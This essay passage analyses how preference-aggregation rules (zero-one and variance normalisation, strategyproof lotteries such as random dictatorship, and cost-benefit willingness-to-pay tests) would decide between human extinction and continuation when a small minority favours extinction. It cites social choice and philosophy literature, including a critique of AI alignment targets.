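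So the scale compares how closely the world matches what each person wants, not how strongly they feel or how well off they are. Suppose one person's worst outcome is that humanity continues, another's is that she spends her life in agony, and both happen. The scale puts both people at 0, but few observers would call them equally badly off. Hausman accepts that the scale conflicts with ordinary judgments like this one, which is why he denies that well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences.

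In a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub replies that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She adds that if a theory of well-being must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories will fail that test too.

Hausman also has to assume that every person's utilities have a top and a bottom. If someone thinks that outcomes can get worse without limit, every option is infinitely far above the bottom of her scale, and her utilities can't be compared with other people's. The top and bottom are the best and worst outcomes the person has ever conceived of, not just the best and worst options in a particular decision. He concedes that, awkwardly, people who are good at imagining misery then count as better off than people who aren't. For the same reason, a majority member with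 a vivid idea of hell would have a smaller stake in preventing E than a neighbour who has never thought about hell.

### An outcome nobody wants

The effect can be large enough to reverse the result. The following illustration applies range normalisation to the standing example and does not come from any of these authors. Add to the menu an outcome T, in which humanity continues in permanent torment. For a majority member, T is *h* times as far below E as C is above it. On her own scale C is at 1, E at 0 and T at −*h*, so the distance from worst to best is 1 + *h*. After normalisation, her stake in C over E is

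1 ÷ (1 + *h*)

Now suppose that the minority minds torment no more than it minds ordinary survival. Its members still score E at 1 and C at 0, so each keeps a stake of 1. E wins if

1,000 × 1 > 999,000 ÷ (1 + *h*), which means *h* > 998

E wins if majority members would rather have humanity end than run a one-in-999 risk of torment. Some people might well have that preference if the torment lasted for thousands of generations, and it is easier to have if humanity ends gradually. If losing descendants is again one-fiftieth as bad for a majority member as dying early, T has to be only about 20 times as bad for her as dying early for E to win.

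Everybody in this example prefers E to T, and adding T changes nobody's preference between E and C. But the community would choose C from a menu of E and C, and E from a menu of all three. Dhillon and Mertens's condition on redundant options does not prevent this. T isn't redundant, because no lottery over E and C is as bad for a majority member as T.

The reversal also depends on why the minority wants humanity to end. A malicious person may not mind other people's torment, but someone who wants extinction in order to prevent suffering would mind it intensely, so her scale would stretch too. If T is *g* times as far below C for her as C is below E, her stake in E over C shrinks to 1 ÷ (1 + *g*), and E wins only if 1 + *h* exceeds 999 × (1 + *g*). Even at *g* = 1, *h* would have to exceed 1,997. Including torment among the options therefore gives malicious people more influence than compassionate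 ones. Adding an option that only the minority dreads reduces the minority's influence. For example, an antinatalist's stake in E over C would shrink if someone added a future in which humanity settled thousands of planets, so whoever chooses the options has a good deal of power over the result.

One remedy is to ignore options that no one has reason to choose. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated options, a weakness of zero-one scales that Arrow had already recognised in 1951. The paper's index of social inefficiency, FLAW, sets the ends of each person's scale using only options on the Pareto frontier, which are those where no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Everybody prefers E to T, so T drops out and each majority member's stake returns to 1. But if a single sadist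 among the million people likes T best, T is back on the frontier and the majority's stake shrinks again.

A community could instead choose fixed points for the scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a slightly more general form of zero-one scaling, which puts a "good" option at 1 and a "bad" option at 0. These are usually, but not necessarily, the best and worst options. Suppose everyone's scale runs from their own early death, while humanity carries on, to C. The majority's stake in preventing E then no longer depends on how bad torment is. But the minority's stake no longer has a limit either, so the rule is in effect the raw sum again. Scaling by each person's best and worst options makes the rule depend on the menu, but it also stops anyone from becoming a utility monster.

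### Equal variance and equal say

Range normalisation uses only two of a person's options and ignores how the rest are spread out. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, think this is a serious fault. They focus on how a person should decide when she is unsure which moral theory is right, but they also offer their methods for comparisons between people.

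Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. On her utilitarian theory, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Utilitarianism loses because its scale covers such extreme outcomes that the lives of one family make up only a tiny part of it. The majority loses for the same reason when torment is one of the options.

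Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of people's utilities, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = average of (utility of an option − mean utility)² over all options

Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives everyone's utilities a variance of 1. A person's stake in E over C is then the difference between her utilities for the two options, divided by the standard deviation of all her utilities.

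The case for this rule rests on the "principle of equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on how a sum of utilities ranks them. If each person's utilities are plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per option, all the possible indifferent people lie on the line where every coordinate is the same. The further a point is from that line, the more say the person has. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving people equal variance puts them all equally far from indifference.

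The same argument supports other rules if distance isn't measured in a straight line. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the argument supports range normalisation. If it means the sum of the differences across all coordinates, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median, a rule the philosophers call MADAM. They prefer variance partly because straight-line distance treats every direction alike, and partly because a separate argument leads to it. In that argument, people have equal say if a tiny increase in any person's weight has the same expected benefit, measured on that person's own normalised scale. If equal say requires only an equal chance of being decisive, the result is a fourth rule, MD, which equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

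In a small menu, variance normalisation handles torment hardly any better than range normalisation. If E, C and T are the only options and all are weighted equally, E wins once *h* exceeds about 998.5. In a large menu, variance normalisation does much better. Suppose there are a million options, and majority members consider half of them as good as C and the rest as bad as E, so that their stake is 2. Replacing one of the bad options with a torment of *h* = 998 reduces their stake to about 0.9. Under range normalisation, the same replacement would reduce it from 1 to 1/999.

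### The person who wants exactly one thing

A different problem arises when there are many options. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines a powerful AI that learns everyone's utilities perfectly, rescales each person's utilities to the same variance and maximises the sum. He introduces Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest to every other. Ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst, since small changes to a nearly ideal world leave it nearly ideal. Cederborg argues that Bob would outvote billions of them, even if they all considered his favourite the worst possible outcome. Almost all of Bob's utilities are the same, so rescaling them to a variance of 1 makes the gap between his favourite and everything else enormous.

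The figures that follow apply his argument to the standing example and are not his own. Let the menu contain *n* equally weighted options. Each minority member scores E at 1 and everything else at 0. The mean is 1/*n*, and the standard deviation is √(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, or about 1/√*n* when *n* is large. The gap of 1 between E and C therefore becomes a stake of about √*n*. Majority members score half the options at 1 and half at 0, with C among the good ones and E among the bad. Their standard deviation is ½, so their stake is 2. E wins if

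1,000 × √*n* > 999,000 × 2, which means √*n* > 1,998

The break-even point is about four million options. For minorities of other sizes, it varies with the square of the number of opponents per supporter, as the last column shows. The middle column gives the corresponding threshold for torment under range normalisation.

| Minority's share | Range: E wins if *h* exceeds | Variance: E wins above about |
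|---|---|---|
| 8 people in 8 billion | 999,999,998 | 4 × 10¹⁸ options |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,998 | 4 trillion options |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 4 million options |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 39,000 options |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 320 options |

One Bob among eight billion people would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg's options exceed that number because they are all the AI systems that could succeed the first one. They include designs in which each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates gives about 10⁴⁰ designs.

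Cederborg says that MADAM and MD have the same flaw. On these assumptions, the flaw is worse under MADAM, where a minority member's stake is about *n* and E wins above roughly 2,000 options, compared with about 4,000 under MD. Range normalisation avoids the problem because Bob's stake cannot exceed 1 however many options there are.

Defenders of variance can reply that the same arithmetic helps people who think E uniquely bad. If majority members score E at 0 and everything else at 1, their standard deviation is also about 1/√*n*, and their stake is also about √*n*. Each person's stake is then about equal, so the majority wins by 999 to 1, as in a headcount. The majority can also win with less extreme scores. With four billion options, a minority member's stake is about 63,000, so each majority member needs a stake of about 63. Their stake is that large if the gap between E and an ordinary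 bad option is about 31 times the gap between an ordinary bad option and a good one, which seems plausible for an ending that kills everyone.

The reply works because variance gives the same stake to someone who thinks one option uniquely good and someone who thinks it uniquely bad. Sen once mentioned another scale, on which a person's worst option scores 0 and the utilities of all *n* options add up to 1. On that scale Bob's stake in his favourite is 1, while someone who thinks E uniquely bad has a stake of only 1 ÷ (*n* − 1) in avoiding it. The minority would win with just over 1,000 options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this scale because it favours people with a few very good options over people with a few very bad ones.

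The reply is weaker if the menu lists many versions of extinction that differ in date or manner. A majority member presumably considers them all about equally terrible. If there are *m* of them, and they make up a small part of the menu, her stake in avoiding any one is about √(*n*/*m*). A minority that wants exactly one of them keeps its stake of √*n*, so it wins if √*m* is greater than 999, which requires about a million versions.

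Most people who want humanity to end probably don't have such specific wishes. An antinatalist who wants births to stop has little reason to care about the exact date. If she likes all *m* endings equally, her stake is also √(*n*/*m*), and the result again depends on the headcount. The danger comes from people with oddly specific wishes, and 1,000 of them would have to share the same wish for their stakes to add up. But with enough options, one person like Bob is enough, and it would be rash to assume that nobody among eight billion people is like him.

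### How to count and weigh the options

Whoever draws up the list of options can count a million ways humanity could end as one option or as a million. Splitting an option into near-duplicates changes everyone's variance without changing anything in the world. A community that uses variance to put people on the same scale therefore has to decide how much weight each option gets.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting options by a fundamental prior, roughly how likely someone would consider each option before learning anything about the world. Unlike an up-to-date estimate, this prior stays the same as people learn more, so the scale doesn't shift from one decision to the next. Weighting this way also removes the effect of splitting an option, since the pieces share the weight of the whole. If E has weight *w*, a person who wants only E has a stake of about 1/√*w*. At a weight of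 one in a thousand, this is about 32, and E loses, nearly 2 million to 32,000. E wins only if its weight is below about one in four million.

Oddly, this means that the less likely E seemed in advance, the more influence its supporters have once it is an option, unless its opponents also regard it as exceptional. People's priors also differ, so someone must choose whose to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that anyone who combines people's preferences under uncertainty has to settle on one set of probabilities anyway. That is fair up to a point, but those probabilities usually only describe risks, while here they also determine how much influence each person has.

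A community must also decide whether to rescale utilities separately for each decision or once for all decisions. Sen called these the narrow and the broad approach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any narrow method can produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every narrow method becomes a majority vote when there are only two options, and majority votes can form such a cycle. If a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, each option loses to another by two to one. A narrow method also doesn't account for one decision mattering more to someone than another, so each person gets the same total influence over the choice of lunch as over the end of humanity.

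The broad approach equalises the average range or variance over all the decisions the community might face, weighted by how likely each is. Its proponents admit that it would be much harder to use, because people rarely know where an option lies among everything they might ever choose. The approach does reduce the problem of torment, because if T is on only one menu in a million, the torment of *h* = 998 barely increases a majority member's average range.

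But averaging the range over many decisions removes the cap on what anyone can have at stake in a single decision. Suppose E is an option in one decision in a million, and the minority cares about nothing else. In every other decision a minority member's range is 0, so her average range is a millionth of her stake in E. Scaling that average to 1 makes her stake in E a million. Now suppose ordinary decisions matter to majority members, on average, a thousandth as much as preventing E. Each of them then has a stake of about 999 in preventing E. The minority's total is 1 billion and the majority's is about 998 million, so E wins narrowly.

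A defender of equal say might accept this, since these minority members have no influence over anything else. Few people are so single-minded, and a minority member who also cares about her job, friends and rent would have a much smaller stake in E. But she could raise that stake by claiming to care only about E.

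## Overstating one's feelings, and the lotteries that make it pointless

The arithmetic so far assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Under a raw sum they have little reason to, because nobody can check a claim about *r*. Suppose each minority member's true stake in E is 2. Together they have 2,000 units against the majority's 999,000, so E loses. But if everyone else reports honestly, a single minority member can bring about E by reporting a stake of just over 997,002.

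The majority can exaggerate too. One of its members can claim that E would make her 2 million units worse off, one of E's supporters can then claim a benefit of 3 million, and so on. Without a limit, whoever names the largest number wins, and the total doesn't measure how anyone feels. If the community caps claims at 10,000, everyone with a view has a reason to claim 10,000, and the sum becomes a headcount that the majority wins.

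Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous to the majority when only the minority does it. With the same cap, 1,000 exaggerators would have 10 million units against 999,000 from honest opponents. Such one-sided exaggeration is quite plausible, because someone who believes that E would prevent all future suffering may consider lying a minor wrong by comparison, while most people, asked how much they would mind the end of humanity, would probably answer honestly.

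### Pushing middling options to the ends of the scale

Scores from 0 to 1 limit exaggeration but don't prevent it. Suppose the options are E, C and the torment T, and an antinatalist thinks C is as much worse than E as T is worse than C. Her honest scores are 1 for E, 0.5 for C and 0 for T. If she thinks T has no chance of winning, the 0.5 she gives C only helps E's rival. By scoring C at 0 instead, she doubles the gap between her scores for E and C from 0.5 to 1.

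Exaggeration can change the result. As before, suppose that for a majority member, T is *h* times as far below E as C is above it. If everyone is honest, E wins only if *h* exceeds 1,997. If only the minority exaggerates, E wins once *h* exceeds 998.

Majority members can exaggerate too. At *h* = 1,500, an honest majority member scores E at about 0.9993, because extinction seems almost ideal compared with torment. If 335 of the 999,000 score E at 0 instead, C wins again. But these 335 then no longer express any preference for E over T, which they would regret if T turned out to have a real chance of winning.

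In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) study how far such exaggeration goes in large elections. They call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between the options and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. The antinatalist's honest ballot isn't extremal, since it is the average of one that scores C at 1 and one that scores C at 0. Nuñez and Laslier prove that two rules that add up scores are equivalent for strategic voters in a large election if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale. When people can give any score from 0 to 1, the extremal ballots contain only zeros and ones, so strategic voters will treat the rule like approval voting, in which people can only approve or not approve of each option.

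The size of the electorate matters because it affects what a voter can know. A member of a small committee might prefer E to a much smaller humanity, and the smaller humanity to C. Before she votes, she might know that either the smaller humanity trails C by 0.3 points or E trails the smaller humanity by 0.4, but not which. If she scores E at 1, the smaller humanity at 0.5 and C at 0, she gets the better result in both cases. If she moved the middle score to 0 or 1, she would get the worse result in one of them.

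In an electorate of a million, she can't know the gaps so precisely. Raising the middle score from 0.5 to 0.6 is about as likely to change the result as raising it from 0.6 to 0.7, so if a small increase helps her, the largest increase helps her most. *Overstating*, an earlier working paper by the same economists, adds that voters in small electorates need not exaggerate, but offering them more grades still doesn't change the set of possible winners much.

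### Two options are safe, three are not

People can also gain by lying under rules that ignore strength of feeling. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any voting rule has this property. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the theorem precisely. If a rule uses ranked ballots, and no chance, to pick a single winner, at least one of the following is true:

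- Someone can gain by misreporting.
- One person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
- The rule has at most two possible outcomes.

A vote between E and C alone has only two outcomes, so it can be strategyproof without a dictator. Majority vote is an example, because someone who votes against her own preference either changes nothing or tips the result towards the option she likes less.

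But "humanity continues" covers many options, including futures with more people or fewer, and with very different governments, technologies and religions. A community could first vote on which future to offer as the alternative to extinction and then vote between that future and E. The two votes together have three or more possible outcomes, so the theorem applies to them.

For example, let R be a future in which one strict religious order governs everyone. Suppose that, unlike in the standing example, C's supporters would rather humanity end than live under R.

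| Group | People | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's supporters | 499,700 | C | E | R |
| R's supporters | 499,300 | R | C | E |
| Minority | 1,000 | E | C | R |

If everyone votes honestly, C beats R by 500,700 to 499,300 and then beats E by 999,000 to 1,000. Now suppose that the minority votes in the first round for R, its least favourite outcome. R wins by 500,300 to 499,700. In the second round, C's supporters join the minority, and E, the minority's favourite, beats R by 500,700 to 499,300.

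The trick works only because so many people consider some continuing future worse than extinction. In the running example, however, the whole majority ranks E last, so E would lose the second round no matter which future won the first.

One way around the theorem is to assume that voters' preferences produce a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. With honest ballots, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both E and R. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, cite strong evidence that real elections usually have such a winner. If there always is one, choosing it is strategyproof. However, this guarantee covers only lies that leave some Condorcet winner in place. If the minority ranks R above C on its ballots, R beats C, C beats E and E beats R, so there is no Condorcet winner. The community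 then needs another rule, under which voters may gain by lying.

### Drawing one ballot at random

Another way around the theorem is to use chance. Under random dictatorship, the community puts everyone's ballot in a hat, draws one and carries out the option ranked first on it. Lying is pointless, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its author gets whatever she put first. Exaggeration is pointless too, because someone with an *r* of 2,000 has the same influence as someone with an *r* of 2.

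Gibbard investigated whether other combinations of voting and chance could do better. He counted a scheme as strategyproof only if nobody could raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever ballots the others cast and whatever utilities lay behind the true ranking. He proved that every such scheme is a lottery over simpler schemes, in each of which either one person's ballot decides the outcome or only two fixed options can win.

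Unanimity requires that an option win for certain if everyone ranks it first. This excludes schemes with two fixed options, because a scheme limited to C and D would pick one of them even if everyone ranked E first. A scheme that uses only one person's ballot must always pick her favourite, because it must do so when everyone agrees with her and its choice can't depend on whether they do. This leaves only lotteries over dictators. If the rule is also anonymous, meaning that it treats everyone alike, each person has the same chance of being the dictator. With three or more options, random dictatorship is therefore the only strategyproof rule that is both unanimous and anonymous.

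Gibbard's theorem covers only ranked ballots, so it leaves open whether a rule could do better by asking for cardinal utilities. Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that it can't. If each person has a single favourite, random dictatorship is still the only candidate, even if people can report how strong their preferences are. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) summarises his result and later work on the same question.

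Without unanimity, a rule can take account of strength of preference by making people accept risk in exchange for influence. Suppose the person drawn must choose between C for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of E and a 90% chance of the miserable future D. On a scale from D at 0 to E at 1, someone who puts C at 0.02 takes the gamble, and someone who puts it at 0.9 turns it down. Neither would gain by making the other's choice. But even if all million people ranked E first, E would happen at most 10% of the time. A community might consider that an advantage, though it would get D nine times as often as E. Charging money for influence is less drastic.

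A weaker standard than Gibbard's may seem better suited to a community of a million, where nobody knows how everyone else will vote. McLennan's *Manipulation in Elections* (2011) requires only that people can't expect to gain by lying if they regard the other ballots as independent draws from a single distribution. With three or more options, random dictatorship is still the only anonymous rule that meets this standard and never picks an option if everyone prefers another. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) extends the argument to rules that may occasionally pick such an option.

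### A small chance, taken many times

In the standing example, the draw picks a minority member with probability 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, so E has a 0.1% chance. The lottery makes lying pointless, but at *r* = 1 it leaves the community 998 units worse off on average than choosing C outright.

The price rises if the community uses the rule repeatedly. It can reverse any other result at the next draw, but it can't reverse E. If a share *p* of the population wants E and the draws are independent, then

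chance of E within *t* draws = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

With *p* = 0.001, this passes 50% at the 693rd draw. That would take almost seven centuries with one draw a year, or about 58 years with one a month.

| Minority's share | Chance of E in one draw | Draws until the chance passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 people in 8 billion | 0.0000001% | about 693 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 693,147 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 693 |
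| 1 in 100 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 7 |

An obvious safeguard is to draw again if the first person drawn chooses E, and to carry out the second person's choice. E then needs two supporters in a row, which happens about once in a million decisions, and the chance that it has happened at least once takes 693,147 decisions to pass 50%. Because this rule is unanimous and anonymous but isn't random dictatorship, Gibbard's theorem implies that someone can gain by lying under it, and the people who can are E's supporters. Suppose one of them likes a much smaller humanity second best. If she is drawn first and names E, she will almost certainly get C, but if she names the smaller humanity, she is certain to get it. Most people in her position would probably ask for less than they want, so the rule fails to be strategyproof only in a way that the majority should welcome.

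Random dictatorship also has no room for compromise. Suppose that under the smaller humanity, each majority member would lose 0.0005 units and each minority member would get a tenth of what she would gain from E. A majority member prefers this compromise because she expects to lose 0.001 units in the draw. A minority member prefers it because the draw gives her, on average, only a thousandth of what she would gain from E. All million people prefer the compromise to the draw, but the draw never selects it because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, a strategyproof rule can avoid producing lotteries that everyone would exchange for another only if the same person decides every time. The draw can still push people to bargain if it is what happens when they fail to agree, as in some proposals for a superintelligent AI.

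People who have more than one favourite cause a further difficulty. Under random serial dictatorship, people are drawn in a random order, and each keeps only their favourites among the options still left. If the first person drawn wants humanity to end but doesn't mind how, the next can choose a gradual ending over a sudden one. But people who don't care whether humanity ends leave that decision to those drawn after them, which gives everyone else more influence. In Coleman and colleagues' sample of March 2024, 27% called extinction neither good nor bad. If 270,000 people in the example were truly indifferent between E and C, E's chance would rise from 0.1% to about 0.14%. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it can produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. Brandl and colleagues prove that with at least four people and four options, every extension of random dictatorship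 that treats all people alike and all options alike either has this defect or lets someone gain by lying.

### Drawing two options at random

If the community gives up unanimity, some rules other than random dictatorship are also strategyproof. Gibbard describes a scheme in which everyone submits a ranking, two options are drawn at random, and the rankings decide between them by majority vote. A false ranking affects the vote only if it reverses the voter's true order of those two options, and if that changes the result, she gets the one she likes less.

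In the standing example, E has no chance of winning under this scheme, because 999,000 people prefer whichever option is drawn with it to E. This holds however often the community uses the scheme and however large *r* is.

The drawback is that a good option can win only if the lottery draws it. If the options are C, D and E, each of the three possible pairs is equally likely to be drawn. C beats both of the others, so it wins two-thirds of the time. In the remaining third, the miserable future D wins by beating E, even if all million people prefer C to D. With ten options, C would be drawn only 20% of the time.

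E's exclusion also depends on the menu. If T replaces D, and the majority prefers extinction to torment, E wins whenever the hat produces E and T, which is a third of the time. A community would therefore have to leave out every future that most people consider worse than extinction. If it could also limit the menu to E and several futures about as good as C, the scheme would work rather well, but whoever wrote the menu would have made most of the decision.

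Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, show that there is little room for improvement. Drawing pairs gives a Condorcet winner a chance of 2/*m* on a menu of *m* options, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee it more for every set of ballots. They also show that the more strictly a community limits the chance of any option that everyone likes less than some other, the more a strategyproof rule must resemble random dictatorship. For example, if no such option may have more than a 1% chance on a menu of ten, the rule must be at least nine-tenths random dictatorship. If the rule also treats everyone alike, E's chance in the running example is at least 0.09%, only slightly less than the original 0.1%.

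If there are three or more voters and all but one rank E last, drawing pairs gives E no chance, because E loses every majority vote. This is a counterexample to a statement in the introduction to *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer 2025). It says that, by a theorem of the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît, every strategyproof rule has some chance of selecting an option that all but one voter rank last.

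Later in the paper, Lederer gives a narrower version, in which no strategyproof rule for three or more options can guarantee that an option wins whenever all but one voter rank it first. Drawing pairs is consistent with this, because it doesn't guarantee C's victory even when everyone ranks C first. So the theorem limits how certain C's victory can be, but doesn't by itself imply that E must have a chance. E must have one if the rule also satisfies unanimity and anonymity, because the rule is then random dictatorship. Reporting strength of feeling would not help either, since the theorem in Benoît (2002), *Strategic manipulation in voting games when lotteries and ties are permitted*, covers rules that use full information about how people rank lotteries.

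### Ignoring a few dissenters

A community could settle for a rule under which lying is pointless for most people but not for everyone. Lederer proposes a variant of random dictatorship in which an option wins for certain if all but at most *k* voters rank it first. Otherwise the community draws a ballot as usual. With *k* = 1,000, C wins for certain in the standing example, and the minority cannot change the result.

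Lying can pay only for someone whose vote would bring an option up to the threshold. Suppose 998,999 people rank C first, 1,000 rank E first, and one voter's favourite is R, with C second and E last. C is one vote short, so an honest vote leads to a draw, which gives her a one-in-a-million chance of R and a 0.1% chance of E. If she names C instead, C wins for certain. Honesty is at least as good for her only if

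*u*(R) − *u*(C) ≥ 1,000 × (*u*(C) − *u*(E))

Lederer's general condition has the same form. With *u*(1), *u*(2) and *u*(*m*) for a voter's utility from her best, second-best and worst options, nobody can gain by lying if every voter satisfies

*u*(1) − *u*(2) ≥ *k* × (*u*(2) − *u*(*m*))

On a scale from 0 to 1, this means her second-best option scores no more than 1/(*k* + 1). Someone who longs for E and puts C at 0.02 and D at 0 satisfies the condition for *k* up to 49. An ordinary majority member almost certainly doesn't satisfy it even for *k* = 1. Her worst option is extinction, so for *k* = 1,000 she would have to consider every continuing future except her favourite nearly as bad as extinction. So the people most likely to lie are those who like several futures and dread extinction.

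Voters who lie to avoid extinction make it less likely, but they can distort the choice among the other futures. Suppose 600,000 people favour C, 399,000 favour R and 1,000 favour extinction (E). If everyone votes honestly, the result is a lottery with a 60% chance of C, a 39.9% chance of R and a 0.1% chance of E. If all of R's supporters named C, they would remove the risk of extinction but lose any chance of R. Each of them would benefit if, for them, the gap between C and E is more than 399 times the gap between R and C. C's supporters could remove the risk by naming R instead, and each side would prefer the other to switch. If a few hundred people on each side refuse to switch, the lottery goes ahead.

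Lederer's second variant avoids the dependence on *k*. An option wins for certain if more than half the voters rank it first, and otherwise every option that at least one voter ranks first has an equal chance. C wins for certain in the standing example. But if the majority split evenly between three continuing futures, E would have a 25% chance, even if only one person in the million wanted it. Honest voting again requires a large gap between a voter's best and second-best options, because the condition is now

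*u*(1) − *u*(2) ≥ (*u*(2) − *u*(3)) + (*u*(2) − *u*(4)) + … + (*u*(2) − *u*(*m*))

Extinction appears in the last term, so the more a voter dreads it, the more strongly she would have to prefer her favourite future to the next best to keep backing it. Few people who dread extinction would have a preference that strong. Faced with a 25% chance of extinction, many would abandon their favourite to help another future win outright.

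Other rules can't do much better. Lederer examines rules that use only how many voters put each option in each place. If such a rule ignores even one dissenter, it can be safe from lies only if people's second-best option is at most halfway up their scale from worst to best. He also examines rules of any form that never select an option when everyone prefers another. When there are three options and each voter's two favourites differ by at most a twenty-thousandth of the gap between the second and the worst, no such rule that is safe from lies can guarantee more than a 99.91% chance to an option that 99.9% of voters rank first. Both results require the rule to be safe from lies however people rank the options, including when unusual voters like C and E almost equally and dread R.

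According to Lederer, the random dictatorship theorem needs only two kinds of voter. Some care almost only about their favourite, and others are almost indifferent between their two favourites but strongly prefer both to everything else. A single-minded supporter of E is close to the first kind, and someone who would be happy with either of two futures but dreads extinction is close to the second.

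## Counting what people would pay

Drawing ballots at random removes any reason to exaggerate, but only because it ignores how strongly people feel. A community can take that into account by asking people to back their preferences with money. Someone who would give up a large sum for an outcome presumably wants it more than whatever else the money could buy her. Economists distinguish willingness to pay, the most a person would give to get an outcome, from willingness to accept, the least she would take to put up with one.

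Cost-benefit analysis adds up these amounts for everyone a decision affects. The US Environmental Protection Agency measures gains and losses this way in its guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024), and bases the practice on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. In Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not have paid the gainers to give it up. If a road is worth $5 million to drivers and costs nearby residents $3 million in noise and dirt, it passes the test even if the residents receive nothing. The reference entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that economists also call this the potential Pareto improvement test, because the compensation is only theoretical.

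Kaldor and Hicks proposed a test meant to judge policies without comparing strengths of feeling between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* lists two main objections to it. The test can contradict itself by ranking each of two situations above the other. Its moral basis is also dubious. If the gainers actually compensate the losers, everyone is better off and the test is unnecessary, and if they don't, the losers remain worse off.

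### What the minority can afford

Suppose everyone names the most they would pay to get their way between E and C. A person who wants E above all else might offer everything she owns, and so might a person who would otherwise be killed. If both groups do, E wins if

1,000 × minority's average wealth > 999,000 × majority's average wealth

For the minority to win, its average member would have to own more than 999 times as much as the average majority member, so one person in a thousand would together own more than half of all wealth. The intensity ratio *r* no longer affects the result, because nobody can offer more than she owns. She might try to borrow more, but few banks would lend for this purpose.

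If wealth is equal, the minority can win only if the majority would pay very little. If everyone has $100,000, the minority can raise $100 million, and the majority can outbid it by offering about $100 each. People whose own lives are at stake would surely pay that. If humanity were to end because births stopped, some childless people might not pay it, but many parents would pay much more.

Real fortunes are far from equal. TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg index put Elon Musk's fortune at $902 billion on 3 December 2026. If someone that rich wanted humanity to end and lived in our community of a million, where everyone else owned $100,000, they could pay about nine times as much as all the others combined.

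Divided among eight billion people, the same fortune comes to about $113 each, so a lone supporter of E would lose if everyone else would pay more than that on average. The next three fortunes total $859 billion by TASS's figures, so their owners and anyone with another $50 billion could also outbid the supporter. Even the ten largest fortunes in International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), which total $2.88 trillion, come to only $360 for each person on Earth. The newspaper cautions that these are estimates, and that much of the wealth is in shares that the owners can't simply cash in.

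So the limit on what people can pay protects the majority well against a tiny group of ordinary means but poorly against a rich one. The encyclopedia objects more generally that these tests favour the rich, who can offer a lot for whatever they want. Suppose that *r* is 1, so both groups feel equally strongly, but an extra dollar matters only a thousandth as much to a minority member as to a majority member. As long as the sums are small compared with what people own, each minority member will bid a thousand times as much as each majority member, and E wins by 1,000,000 to 999,000.

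An analyst can correct for this by giving a rich person's dollars less weight. But to choose the weights, she has to judge how much a dollar means to different people, which is the kind of comparison Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid.

### What would you take to be killed?

The analysis so far has counted how much members of the majority would pay to survive. An analyst could instead ask each of them how much money they would accept to let humanity end.

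For a sudden ending, the answer follows from an argument about ordinary deaths. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome (1978) considered government projects that kill someone. He assumed that the victim dies immediately and can't leave money to anyone. No finite sum can then compensate the victim, "simply because money is no good to him when he is dead", so the cost of his death, measured by willingness to accept, is infinite.

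A sudden ending has 999,000 unwilling victims, and even one would be enough to make it fail the test. The minority's gains are finite, because its members can pay only what they own. So E fails at any *r*, however rich its supporters are.

Broome thought a project that kills someone might still be right. He imagined one that would save millions of people from great suffering but was bound to kill somebody, and so would also fail the test. On his reading, passing the test can show that a project is good if the gainers actually pay, but failing it shows nothing. He thought money is a poor unit for measuring death, just as roses are a poor unit for measuring any major loss. No number of roses would make up for such a loss, but nobody would infer from this that it is infinitely bad.

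This makes the result much less reassuring. The test blocks a sudden ending, but it would equally block a very good project that was certain to kill one particular person, so it doesn't identify anything especially bad about killing everyone.

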